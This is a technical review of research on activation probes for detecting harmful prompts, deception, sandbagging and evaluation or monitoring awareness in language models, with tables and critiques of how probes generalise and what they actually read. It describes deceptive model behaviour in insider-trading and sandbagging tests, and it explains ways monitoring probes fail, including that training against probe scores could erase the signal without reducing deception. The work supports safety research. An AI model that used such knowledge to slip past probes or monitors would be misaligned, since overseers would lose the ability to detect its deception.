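In the example with a harm feature and a word cue, the simplest subspace probe scores each prompt along the first principal component of the training activations. This component depends on the total covariance, which includes both the variation within the classes and the variation from the gap of 2 between them on each coordinate. The within-class variances are 1 for harm and 0.25 for the cue, so the total variances are 2 and 1.25. The covariance between the two features is 1, and the first component points along (1, 0.69).

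The table compares this component with Fisher's direction, then swaps the two variances.

| Within-class variance (harm, cue) | Direction | AUROC in training | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25 | First component (1, 0.69) | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.66 |
| | Fisher (1, 4) | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.03 |
| 0.25, 1 | First component (0.69, 1) | 0.988 | 0.823 | 0.34 |
| | Fisher (4, 1) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.97 |

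When the gaps are equal, the first component gives more weight to the feature that varies more within each class, while Fisher's discriminant gives more weight to the one that varies less. PCA therefore does better under this shift if the concept is the noisier feature and worse if the cue is. The training AUROCs are the same in both halves of the table, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in.

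Projection helps only if the subspace leaves out more of the cue than of the concept. In the top half of the table, the first component keeps 68% of the harm coordinate's squared length and 32% of the cue's. In the bottom half, these shares are reversed. A subspace chosen at random keeps about the same share of every feature, so on average it doesn't leave out more of the cue than of the concept.

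A principal component can carry plenty of information about new data and still make a probe trained on the old data fail. With the original variances, the second component points along (−0.69, 1), and a probe that uses it alone has an AUROC of 0.69 in training. When the cue becomes uninformative, the AUROC falls to 0.13. The component still separates the classes well, but in the opposite direction, so the weights learned from the old data have the wrong sign.

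The ideal subspace here contains only the harm coordinate. A probe trained inside it would score 0.921 when the cue is uninformative, the highest score any linear probe trained on the new data could reach.

### Components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars looked for such a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained logistic-regression probes on role-play lies and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging, settings that Apollo Research had used for its deception probe. They split insider trading into two tests, one of whether the model hides its use of a tip when it writes a report and one of whether it denies using the tip when asked. They dropped responses GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which left only 231 role-play responses for training.

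A probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the denials and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers also trained probes directly on each target dataset, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 in cross-validation. The 100 components therefore contain enough information to detect the lies, but training on role-play gives them the wrong weights.

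To find better components, the researchers ran a greedy search over all 100. The search starts with no components, and each step adds the one that most raises the AUROC on the target data for a probe trained on role-play. It stops when no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001. The search therefore uses the target labels to choose components, although the probe's weights come from training on the role-play labels.

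The search kept an average of 15 components for the reports, 8 for the denials and 14 for sandbagging. The table shows results for the two harder targets, including those of a method, described below, that uses no target data.

| Probe | Use of target labels | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
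| Components chosen by greedy search | Choosing components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, 100 components | Training | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that the greedy result is an upper bound on what selection could achieve. The search was scored on held-out target examples, but it needed many other labelled examples from the same target. Training directly on those other examples works slightly better.

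The search also probably did not find one general subspace for deception. In the published lists, no component was chosen for all three targets, and the lists for the two insider-trading tests have no components in common. Five components each appear on two of the three lists, while random lists of the same lengths would be expected to share about four. This doesn't rule out a shared structure, because different components may carry overlapping information, but the experiment only demonstrates a good subspace for each target separately.

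Simpler ways of choosing components didn't work on the harder targets. The highest-variance components did much worse than the same number chosen by the greedy search. The components with the largest weights in a role-play probe did about as well as the full activation. Ten of that probe's fifteen largest weights were on the first twelve components, whereas the greedy search mostly chose later ones.

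Even ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the target data was unreliable. It worked well for the reports but did worse than chance on sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate the target classes well and still get the wrong sign from the role-play data, as the second component does in the two-feature example.

### Choosing directions without target labels

A usable method has to choose its directions without labels from the new data. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini do this by interpreting each of the 100 components. They showed it the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples for each component. GPT-5-mini described the contrast between the two groups, then rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers told it to give low ratings to directions that reflected surface cues or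 task-specific wording.

The researchers rated every component twice and kept the 19 that scored 6, the highest score any component received, both times. A probe trained on these closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the greedy search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. The comparison provides little information on the denials because the full-activation probe already performed well there.

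The ratings partly match the greedy search's choices. A direction contrasting denial or deflection with giving details scored 6, and the search had chosen it for two targets. But the search had also chosen a direction that scored only 3, which seemed to contrast medical language with project updates. The researchers didn't remove any of these directions while the model was running, so the descriptions remain guesses about what the directions represent.

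The 19 chosen components did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the 81 left over. But both comparison sets include many of the early components that the role-play probe relied on, so almost any set that avoided those might have done well. Randomly chosen sets of 19 would be a fairer test. The experiment also covers only one model and one source dataset, with an unusually small training set. Apollo Research's probe did better in the same settings without projection, although it used a much larger Llama model and different training data.

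Another approach takes the directions from different data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions while playing different characters. Eight were deceptive, such as a spin doctor and a "plausible denier", and seven were honest, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. The questions asked how much to disclose in awkward situations, such as handing over a project whose problems reflect badly on you.

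They averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. The first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the model's default assistant persona near the honest group. They did the same for sycophancy with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. Then they projected activations from five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets onto the leading persona components and trained probes on the resulting coordinates.

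These probes transferred better than probes on the full activation for most pairs of different datasets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. The sycophancy datasets, for example, fell into two groups, and projection helped probes trained on one group work on the other. Projection sometimes made probes worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as we would expect if it removes cues that work only in that dataset. A combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

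Mahadik and Skapars compared the persona components with random subspaces and with the datasets' own principal components. The first comparison tests whether having fewer dimensions is enough, and the second tests whether the personas add anything to ordinary PCA. Both controls are needed to claim that persona directions are special.

Even so, part of the gain may come from better training data rather than from restricting the probe. With a single persona component, logistic regression fits only a sign and a threshold, so it ranks examples by their position along the persona direction, or in the reverse order, whichever dataset it is trained on. Such a probe is effectively a linear probe trained on personas, and it would transfer well if the personas were a more varied source of examples than any one dataset.

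### Code in a different language

Campos and colleagues published a broader comparison in November 2026. They had models write programs and then give a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. The researchers used activations from just before the verdict to predict either whether the program worked or whether the verdict was right. They trained the probes on one programming language and tested them on another, using different problems for each.

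The researchers compared a linear probe on the full activation, LAT, and a probe on six dimensions chosen for their effect on the model's verdict. Each cell in the table gives two average AUROCs, the first for the training language and the second for a new one.

| Prediction | Model | Full activation | Six dimensions | LAT | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.758 → 0.728 | – | 0.644 → 0.643 |
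| | gpt-oss-20b | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.713 → 0.646 | – | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| Program works | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.807 → 0.799 | 0.759 → 0.755 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.846 → 0.666 | 0.760 → 0.666 | 0.696 → 0.691 |

The six-dimensional subspace probe outperforms the full probe most clearly when predicting whether Qwen's verdicts are right. But the two probes also differ in training and scoring on this task. The subspace probe learns to predict the verdict and uses its confidence as the score, while the full probe trains directly on whether verdicts are right. When predicting whether a program works, both probes use the same labels and scoring rule, and the subspace probe is ahead by 0.020 in Qwen and behind by 0.027 in gpt-oss.

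The probes transferred less well to a new type of task than to a new language. When Campos and colleagues trained on algorithm puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, both probes of Qwen's verdicts scored just below chance, at 0.480 and 0.485. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the full probe scored 0.516 and the six-dimensional probe 0.695. The model's own confidence, which needs no training, scored 0.669.

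The high AUROCs for working programs also overstate how well the probes detect correctness, because much of the signal is how hard the problem is. In the training language, a probe that read Qwen's activations before the model had written any code did as well as one that read them after the model had seen the program. When the researchers compared programs for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64, so projection had not separated correctness from difficulty.

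### Better directions or fewer of them

A projection can improve a probe just by reducing overfitting. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a study of hallucination, separates this effect from the effect of which directions are chosen. Its probes detect answers containing claims that aren't supported by the documents the answering model was given. A separate "observer" model reads the documents, the question and the answer, and the probes use the observer's activations.

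Probes trained on the full activations from 15,090 answers fitted the training data almost perfectly in one observer (AUROC 0.9995), but across four observers their AUROC on test data was only 0.786–0.851. Projecting the activations onto the first 512 principal components raised the test AUROC to 0.879–0.894.

But those full-activation probes used a default penalty on large weights. When Rathmayr and colleagues tried eleven penalty strengths and picked one using the training data alone, the full-activation probes reached 0.886–0.900, slightly ahead of the projected probes in every observer. The researchers kept the projection only because it worked without this tuning.

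The two remedies have similar effects because both limit the use of directions with little variance. In linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared weights, the weight along a principal component with variance s² is multiplied by

s² / (s² + λ)

compared with its value without a penalty. If λ is 1, components with variances of 9, 1 and 1/9 keep 90%, 50% and 10% of their weight. Projecting onto the first two would keep 100%, 100% and 0%. Logistic regression behaves in a similar way, though the formula isn't exact. Neither method removes a cue that has a lot of variance.

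The hallucination comparison used training and test data from the same benchmark, so it doesn't show which remedy works better when the data shift. But it shows that a subspace probe should be compared with a well-regularised linear probe. Mahadik and Skapars used their software's default penalty and had at most 599 training examples for activations with about 3,000 coordinates, so their ordinary probes may have been weaker than necessary. Yoo and Skapars also used one fixed penalty.

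However, overfitting can't explain all the gains. In the deception experiment, keeping the same number of high-variance components worked less well than the greedy search on the harder targets. For the insider-trading reports, the search selected components 89, 93 and 97. A stronger penalty would shrink the weights on these components more than those on the early ones. The full-activation probe was also less flexible than one might expect from its 4,096 weights, because a penalty on squared weights keeps them within the span of the training examples, which has at most 230 dimensions for 231 standardised examples.

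Campos and colleagues tested more directly whether the choice of directions mattered by replacing their six-dimensional subspace with random ones of the same size. For Qwen's verdicts in new languages, probes on the learned subspace scored 0.70–0.75, while probes on the random ones scored 0.48–0.61. In gpt-oss, the result depended on the layer. At some layers, swapping the learned subspace between inputs changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet probes on it scored only 0.52–0.58 in new languages, no better than probes on random subspaces. A subspace can therefore control a model's answer even when probes on it cannot reliably detect whether that answer is right.

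### One direction per layer

The mean difference is the simplest subspace that uses labels. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested it on harmful prompts, using nine chat models and seven safety benchmarks. They scored prompts at every layer, either along the mean difference or with a logistic regression trained on the full activation. A separate logistic regression then combined the scores from all layers.

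On familiar data, the mean-difference version had an AUROC of 0.911 and the logistic-regression version 0.954. The table shows the results when the researchers left one benchmark out of training and tested on it.

| Benchmark left out | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
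| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Logistic regression did better than the mean difference on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data neither was ahead on average. The mean difference had its largest advantage on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages, and its largest disadvantage on DoNotAnswer. These results give little reason to prefer either method if you expect a shift but don't know what kind.

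Sim and Park argue that class means are more stable on three benchmarks they had labeled hard before comparing methods: BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured how well each method separated the classes in the later layers, using essentially a signal-to-noise ratio. On the hard benchmarks, the mean difference kept 92% of the separation it had in training, while logistic regression kept 31%.

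These percentages exaggerate the practical difference, because logistic regression started from a separation of 2.80 and the mean difference from 1.06. On the hard benchmarks, their separations fell to 0.85 and 0.95, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.75 under the Gaussian formula. The separation measure also ignores the sign of the gap, so a layer that ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones would still count as separating them.

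The full *Geometry-Lite* probe adds distances to neighbouring training prompts and a summary of how each prompt's scores change through the layers. These extra features helped most on familiar kinds of prompt. The full probe had the best average AUROC on familiar data, at 0.955, but on the three hard benchmarks it scored 0.821, while a version that used only distances to the two class averages scored 0.837. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts, the simpler version caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts and the full version caught 29.1%.

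### Labelling the cue as well as the concept

If researchers know which cue is making a probe unreliable, they can label it, train a classifier to detect it, and try to remove it by erasing the direction the classifier learns. But when the cue and the concept are correlated, erasing that direction also removes some of the concept.

Suppose that harmful content raises the harm coordinate by 2, that alarming words raise the cue coordinate by 2, and that 80% of prompts with alarming words are harmful, compared with 20% of those without. The average difference between prompts with and without alarming words is then (1.2, 2), where the 1.2 arises because those with alarming words are more often harmful. Erasing that direction leaves only scores along (1, −0.6). On this scale, a harmful prompt would average 2 without alarming words but only 0.8 with them, so the erasure has reversed the cue's effect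 instead of removing it.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) address this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. Their method needs two labels for every training example, one for the concept and one for the cue. It fits a logistic regression for each label, training the two together and keeping their weight vectors perpendicular. If the cue classifier's vector tilts towards the concept, the concept classifier's vector must tilt away from the cue, which makes the concept classifier fit the data worse. The constraint therefore makes the two classifiers less likely to share directions.

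One pair of directions may not be enough, so the method repeats the process in two nested loops:

1. Fit the perpendicular pair, remove the concept direction from the data, and repeat until no clear concept direction remains.
2. Take the cue direction found at that point and add it to the cue subspace.
3. Return to the original data, remove the cue subspace found so far, and start again.

The method stops when no remaining direction predicts the cue both better than chance and better than it predicts the concept. Iterative nullspace projection requires only that a direction predict the cue better than chance, so it can go on to remove directions that mainly represent the concept.

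Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on data where a cue accompanied the concept and tested them on data where it didn't. In a set of bird photographs, the concept was whether the bird was a waterbird and the cue was whether the background was water. On these photographs and a second set of images, their method beat LEACE and iterative nullspace projection, especially when the concept and the cue were strongly correlated. On text, where the concept was whether one sentence contradicted another and the cue was "!!" at the end, the method did about as well as LEACE. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning the language model had made the concept and the cue overlap.

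That result is a reason for caution about harmfulness probes, because the method assumes that the concept and the cue have at least some informative directions that are perpendicular. Whether this assumption holds also depends on how the activations are scaled, since rescaling the coordinates, as researchers often do before training a probe, changes which directions are perpendicular.

The larger limitation of joint estimation is that someone has to identify and label the cue first, so it can't remove a cue nobody has noticed. A researcher who can label the cue may be able to balance the training prompts instead, as XSTest does. Joint estimation is more useful when some combinations are rare, though its tests still need examples of all four. Fomin's projection, which removed the directions that identify datasets, didn't require knowing the individual cues, but it barely helped.

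### Non-linear probes

A non-linear probe can combine features in ways that a weighted sum can't. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add higher powers of the activation's projections:

score = b + w·x + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·x)³ + …

Each sum runs over 64 learned directions, and the probe has terms up to the fifth power. The squared term depends only on the activation's projection onto the 64 directions uᵣ, so this term is a subspace probe added to the linear one. The researchers train the terms one after another and keep the earlier ones fixed. A system can then compute the higher terms only for prompts that the linear term leaves unclear.

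The researchers trained the probes on about 70,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, which includes many deliberate attempts to get around safety training, and measured their F1 scores. F1, given here out of 100, is high only if a probe catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
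| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The validation prompts came from the training collection, and the test prompts came from a separate set. The polynomial probes scored higher than the linear probes on both, by at most 1.35 points on the test set. But both kinds of probe lost between 9 and 13 points from validation to test. The polynomial probes' extra terms did little to reduce this larger drop, which came from the change in data.

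Other comparisons with small neural networks support the same conclusion. Bhandari and colleagues found that these networks beat every linear probe tested on familiar trivia questions, from the tenth layer onwards in all three models. They cite poor covariance estimates in the linear method as a possible reason, so the advantage may not come from the networks' ability to draw curved boundaries. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports that a neural network trained on textbook-style medical text improved on logistic regression by an average of 0.037 AUROC, but the difference was within the margin of error in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style.

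A more flexible probe can also learn more accidental patterns. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tested probes for grammatical features and the identity of words, and measured their selectivity, meaning how much better a probe does on real labels than on arbitrary ones. In all of the six languages tested except Turkish, neural-network probes were usually no more selective than linear probes, and often less so.

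The strongest evidence for more complex probes comes from FAR.AI's axial probe, which clearly beat the linear ones at monitoring Kimi K3. But the axial probe also combines information across layers and tokens, so its advantage may come from its inputs rather than the shape of its decision boundary.

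## Tests of what a probe reads

Good results on new data don't prove that a probe is faithful, so researchers use several other tests to check what it detects. The weakest tests only rule out memorisation, while the strongest alter the model's activations as it runs and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. The random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus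 its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it learned meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Limiting the linear probe to ten learned dimensions, which makes it a subspace probe, lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points and raised its selectivity to 33.0.

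Selectivity depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. In the table above, the same linear probe ranges from 65% to 76%. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is too unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label.

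For safety probes, the bigger problem is that the test is too easy to pass. A harmfulness probe that only detects alarming words would still be highly selective, because those words predict the real labels and not the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the target property.

The test is informative only if the random labels are assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang's version works because it labels words, and the same words appear in both. Whole prompts rarely repeat, so a probe trained on randomly labelled prompts will score near chance on held-out ones, however poor the probe is.

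*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by identifying the position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

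The equivalent for harmful requests would be to shuffle labels within each dataset. In 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets every prompt has the same label, so shuffling would change nothing there, and a control probe trained on the shuffled labels might score nearly as well as the real one. That result would suggest that the data can't distinguish a probe that detects harmfulness from one that detects which dataset a prompt came from.

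### Text-only classifiers and untrained networks

A text-only baseline is harder to beat than probes trained on shuffled labels, because it can use any cue in the wording that predicts the real labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models explain people's behaviour, probes trained on the real labels consistently beat those trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. But across models and layers, they didn't always beat a classifier that used only the words of the scenario.

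How much this test shows depends on the strength of the text classifier. The XSTest probes discussed earlier beat word and character counts, but other harm probes did no better than classifiers trained on sentence embeddings. Harmfulness is a property of the text, so a good enough text classifier can detect it too, and matching or beating a probe doesn't prove that the probe reads only wording. Lies about a hidden goal shouldn't be detectable from the text alone, so if a text-only classifier does well on them, the dataset probably contains cues that reveal which statements are lies.

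Another baseline is the same network before training. Its weights are random, so it has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input. Each token starts as its own random vector, and in thousands of dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular. The average activation over a prompt therefore roughly encodes how often each word appears, and a linear probe can use this to detect telltale words.

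If a probe does as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that the model learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a probe with probes on many randomly reinitialised copies of the model, 100 in its own experiments. Comparing it only with random guessing doesn't separate what the network computes from what was already in the input.

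Harmfulness probes can fail this test badly. Researchers trained mean-difference probes for seven kinds of harm on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. The AUROC was about 0.9 or higher even at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the AUROC fell to about 0.6–0.8 at the early checkpoints but stayed high for the fully trained models. The finished model therefore represents something beyond vocabulary, but the original test couldn't have shown this.

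Probes on the randomly initialised checkpoint scored only about 0.5–0.7 when the harmless prompts were Wang and colleagues' rewrites of malicious prompts, which keep the original sentence structure. Early scores were high again when the harmless prompts were the paraphrased versions, which have a different sentence structure. These results come from an exploratory forum post about one model's training run, so the exact figures need replication. But they fit Wang and colleagues' finding that even first-layer probes could separate familiar datasets.

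A good score on an untrained network doesn't prove that the probe on the trained network uses the same cue. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the probe on the untrained network scores within 0.3 points of the probe on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity is much lower. They infer that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual words.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs directly test whether a probe is reading a specific cue rather than the concept. Researchers change one and keep the other fixed, then check which change moves the probe's score. XSTest and Schwarz's paired requests change the concept and keep the cue, but a complete design also includes pairs that change the cue and keep the concept.

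*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied such a design to probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used for real. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while real users write freely. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue dataset as casually worded test prompts. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The figures are the percentages of prompts the probes classified as tests.

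| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and context linked | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The output of the probe in the first row tracks format almost perfectly but barely tracks context. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training classes. A more academic tone made no difference either.

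The second row is weaker evidence that the retrained probe detects evaluation. The "casual tests" are all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and little about them indicates a test. Because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, a probe could classify the casual tests correctly by recognising that dataset. Devbunova describes the dialogue lines as only an approximation.

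Rewriting requests so that they match can also introduce new differences between them. In Devbunova's first version, the rewriting model had sometimes filled in answers, and the probe flagged only 55–70% of the rewritten requests. Removing these answers, which had gone unnoticed, raised the share to 94–95%.

Matched tests can show that a probe with a good overall score relies on a misleading cue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a lie probe that scored 0.90 on models playing characters with false beliefs, but 0.105, far below chance, on a test designed to separate lying from complying with instructions. Adding questions in which the model had to give the opposite answer raised the scores to 0.98 and 1.00 respectively. However, a probe can pass every such test and still rely on a cue that none of them varied.

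### Deleting a suspect span

If researchers suspect that a probe is responding to a particular phrase, they can delete the phrase and score the prompts again. As a control, they should also delete random spans of the same length, since any deletion might disrupt the activations.

In a forum post, an independent researcher describes testing a probe for monitoring awareness, meaning whether a model believes someone is observing it. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing one tag from the system prompt cut this to 0.50, while removing random spans of the same length had little effect. The researcher concludes that the probe was reading the prompt's text instead of the model's internal state.

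Deleting the tag shows that the score depended entirely on it, but not that the probe was reading the tag's wording. The tag was also how the model could infer that it was being observed. Without it, the monitored and unmonitored prompts no longer differed in the relevant way, so even a perfectly faithful probe would have fallen to 0.50. A better test would express the tag's information in other words, or keep the tag but state that it no longer means anything. If the score still depended on the tag's presence in both cases, the probe would be reading the wording.

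### Steering and ablation

The remaining tests change the activations instead of the prompt. Researchers can steer with the probe's direction or ablate it by removing the activations' component along that direction.

Steering can succeed with a direction that the model barely uses. Suppose that refusal depends on the first of two coordinates that later layers read, and that a probe's direction is (0.1, 0.995), mostly along a correlated feature. The activation is (3, 3). Subtracting 30 times the probe's direction brings the first coordinate down to zero, so the refusal disappears. But the activation's component along that direction is only 3.3. Ablation removes just that component, which lowers the first coordinate by 11%, from 3 to 2.67.

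Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, can change behaviour with any direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to those the model uses, if the addition is large enough. It therefore shows that a direction can influence the model. Ablation removes the direction to measure how much it normally contributes to the model's behaviour. Researchers also need to ablate random directions for comparison, because damaging the activations can itself change behaviour.

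The researcher who tested the monitoring probe built an audit tool, SIEVE, which requires both interventions and a comparison with the text. The researcher checked the tool on a direction known to control refusal. On prompts with matched trigger words, the direction had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Ablating it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction changed the rate by 2 points. The steering results were less clear, because adding the direction raised refusals to 98%, but subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, about as much as a perpendicular direction did.

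SIEVE rated the evidence for Apollo Research's deception probe insufficient because the published work didn't include the interventions the tool requires. This rating is not evidence against the probe's ability to detect deception.

Another forum post proposes a necessity check that developers could repeat whenever they update a model. It starts from the observation that a mean-difference direction may mix a part that the model uses with a correlated feature. The check has four steps:

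1. Compute the ordinary mean difference.
2. Compute a corrected version after removing the direction along which activations vary most within the classes.
3. If the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, keep the ordinary version, and otherwise use the corrected one.
4. Ablate the chosen direction at every token. Accept it only if the behaviour changes in the expected direction and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

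In a Gemma model, ablating the ordinary mean difference for refusal increased refusals by 3 percentage points, while ablating the corrected version reduced them by 17. Logistic regression also found a direction that worked for refusal in that model, but its direction for sycophancy in a Llama model failed, while the ordinary mean difference succeeded. All of the directions could steer the behaviour, so steering tests alone would not have revealed these differences.

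Across 22 test cases, covering refusal and sycophancy in four model families, the check accepted all 17 directions that worked and flagged the other five. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a direction "works" if ablating it changes the behaviour, and the check's last step measures exactly that. The 22 cases therefore mainly test the rule for choosing between two directions. The author also chose the 0.80 cut-off using the same cases, though any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same choices. Nobody knows yet whether the cut-off suits other behaviours.

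### Information that survives ablation

A more basic objection is that the information often survives the removal of one direction, as gender did in BERT. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, ablating its direction leaves (0, y). The model will fail if it uses the first copy but won't be affected if it uses the second. Either way, a new probe can still read y perfectly. So neither a large change in the model's behavior nor the lack of any change shows whether the model needs the information in general.

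Jiang tested this on small networks that had to keep track of something, such as whether a string had contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang ablated one direction, newly trained probes recovered their original accuracy in every case checked. On two of the tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their performance when one direction was ablated. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another, up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, and found that the networks relied heavily on representations that had looked unused. They lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, but at most 4% when random subspaces of the same size were removed.

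Iterative removal adds uncertainty because it can take out far more dimensions than the concept needs, as the comparison with LEACE showed, and some of them may hold other information the model needs. Removing random subspaces as a comparison controls for the number of dimensions but not for how much useful information each one contains. Jiang's networks are also tiny, and the tasks are artificial. Still, training a new probe after an ablation takes very little compute, and the result is hard to interpret without it.

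Much of what a probe reads may not affect the model's behaviour, even when the probe's direction does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe's direction into features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing such shared features flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

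The difference shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Some difference is also expected, because they selected the shared features for their effect on the answer. The flips didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and four changed the other way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise reports that, in two small models, the features behind a probe's score mostly differ from those that drive what the models write.

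### Truth probes and an assumed persona

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports an example of this gap. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed between 41% and 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

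Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0–13%, which suggests that the persona does not change the answers mainly by changing what the model represents as true. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect.

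So the probes tracked the answers closely, but the directions they read did not account for most of the influence on those answers. As Jiang objects, the models may store the same information in other directions. The small effects would count against this only if new probes also failed after the ablation. Ghosh, whose account is a short forum post on linear probes, is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism.

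### Whether an alarm needs a causal signal

Someone who only wants an alarm could argue that none of this matters, since a barometer is useful for predicting storms even though it doesn't cause them. Ying and colleagues' later experiments give this view some support. Steering with the general truth direction they found made Llama-8B less truthful, while steering with most of the domain-specific directions made it slightly more truthful. They suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring even if they are poor for changing behaviour.

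A signal the model doesn't use is usually thought less likely to persist when the inputs or the model change. If a model needs an internal feature to deceive, new kinds of deception that work the same way must also involve that feature. A signal that is only a by-product of deception can disappear while the deception continues. Fine-tuning could remove it by accident, and training that penalises high probe scores could remove it without making the model more honest.

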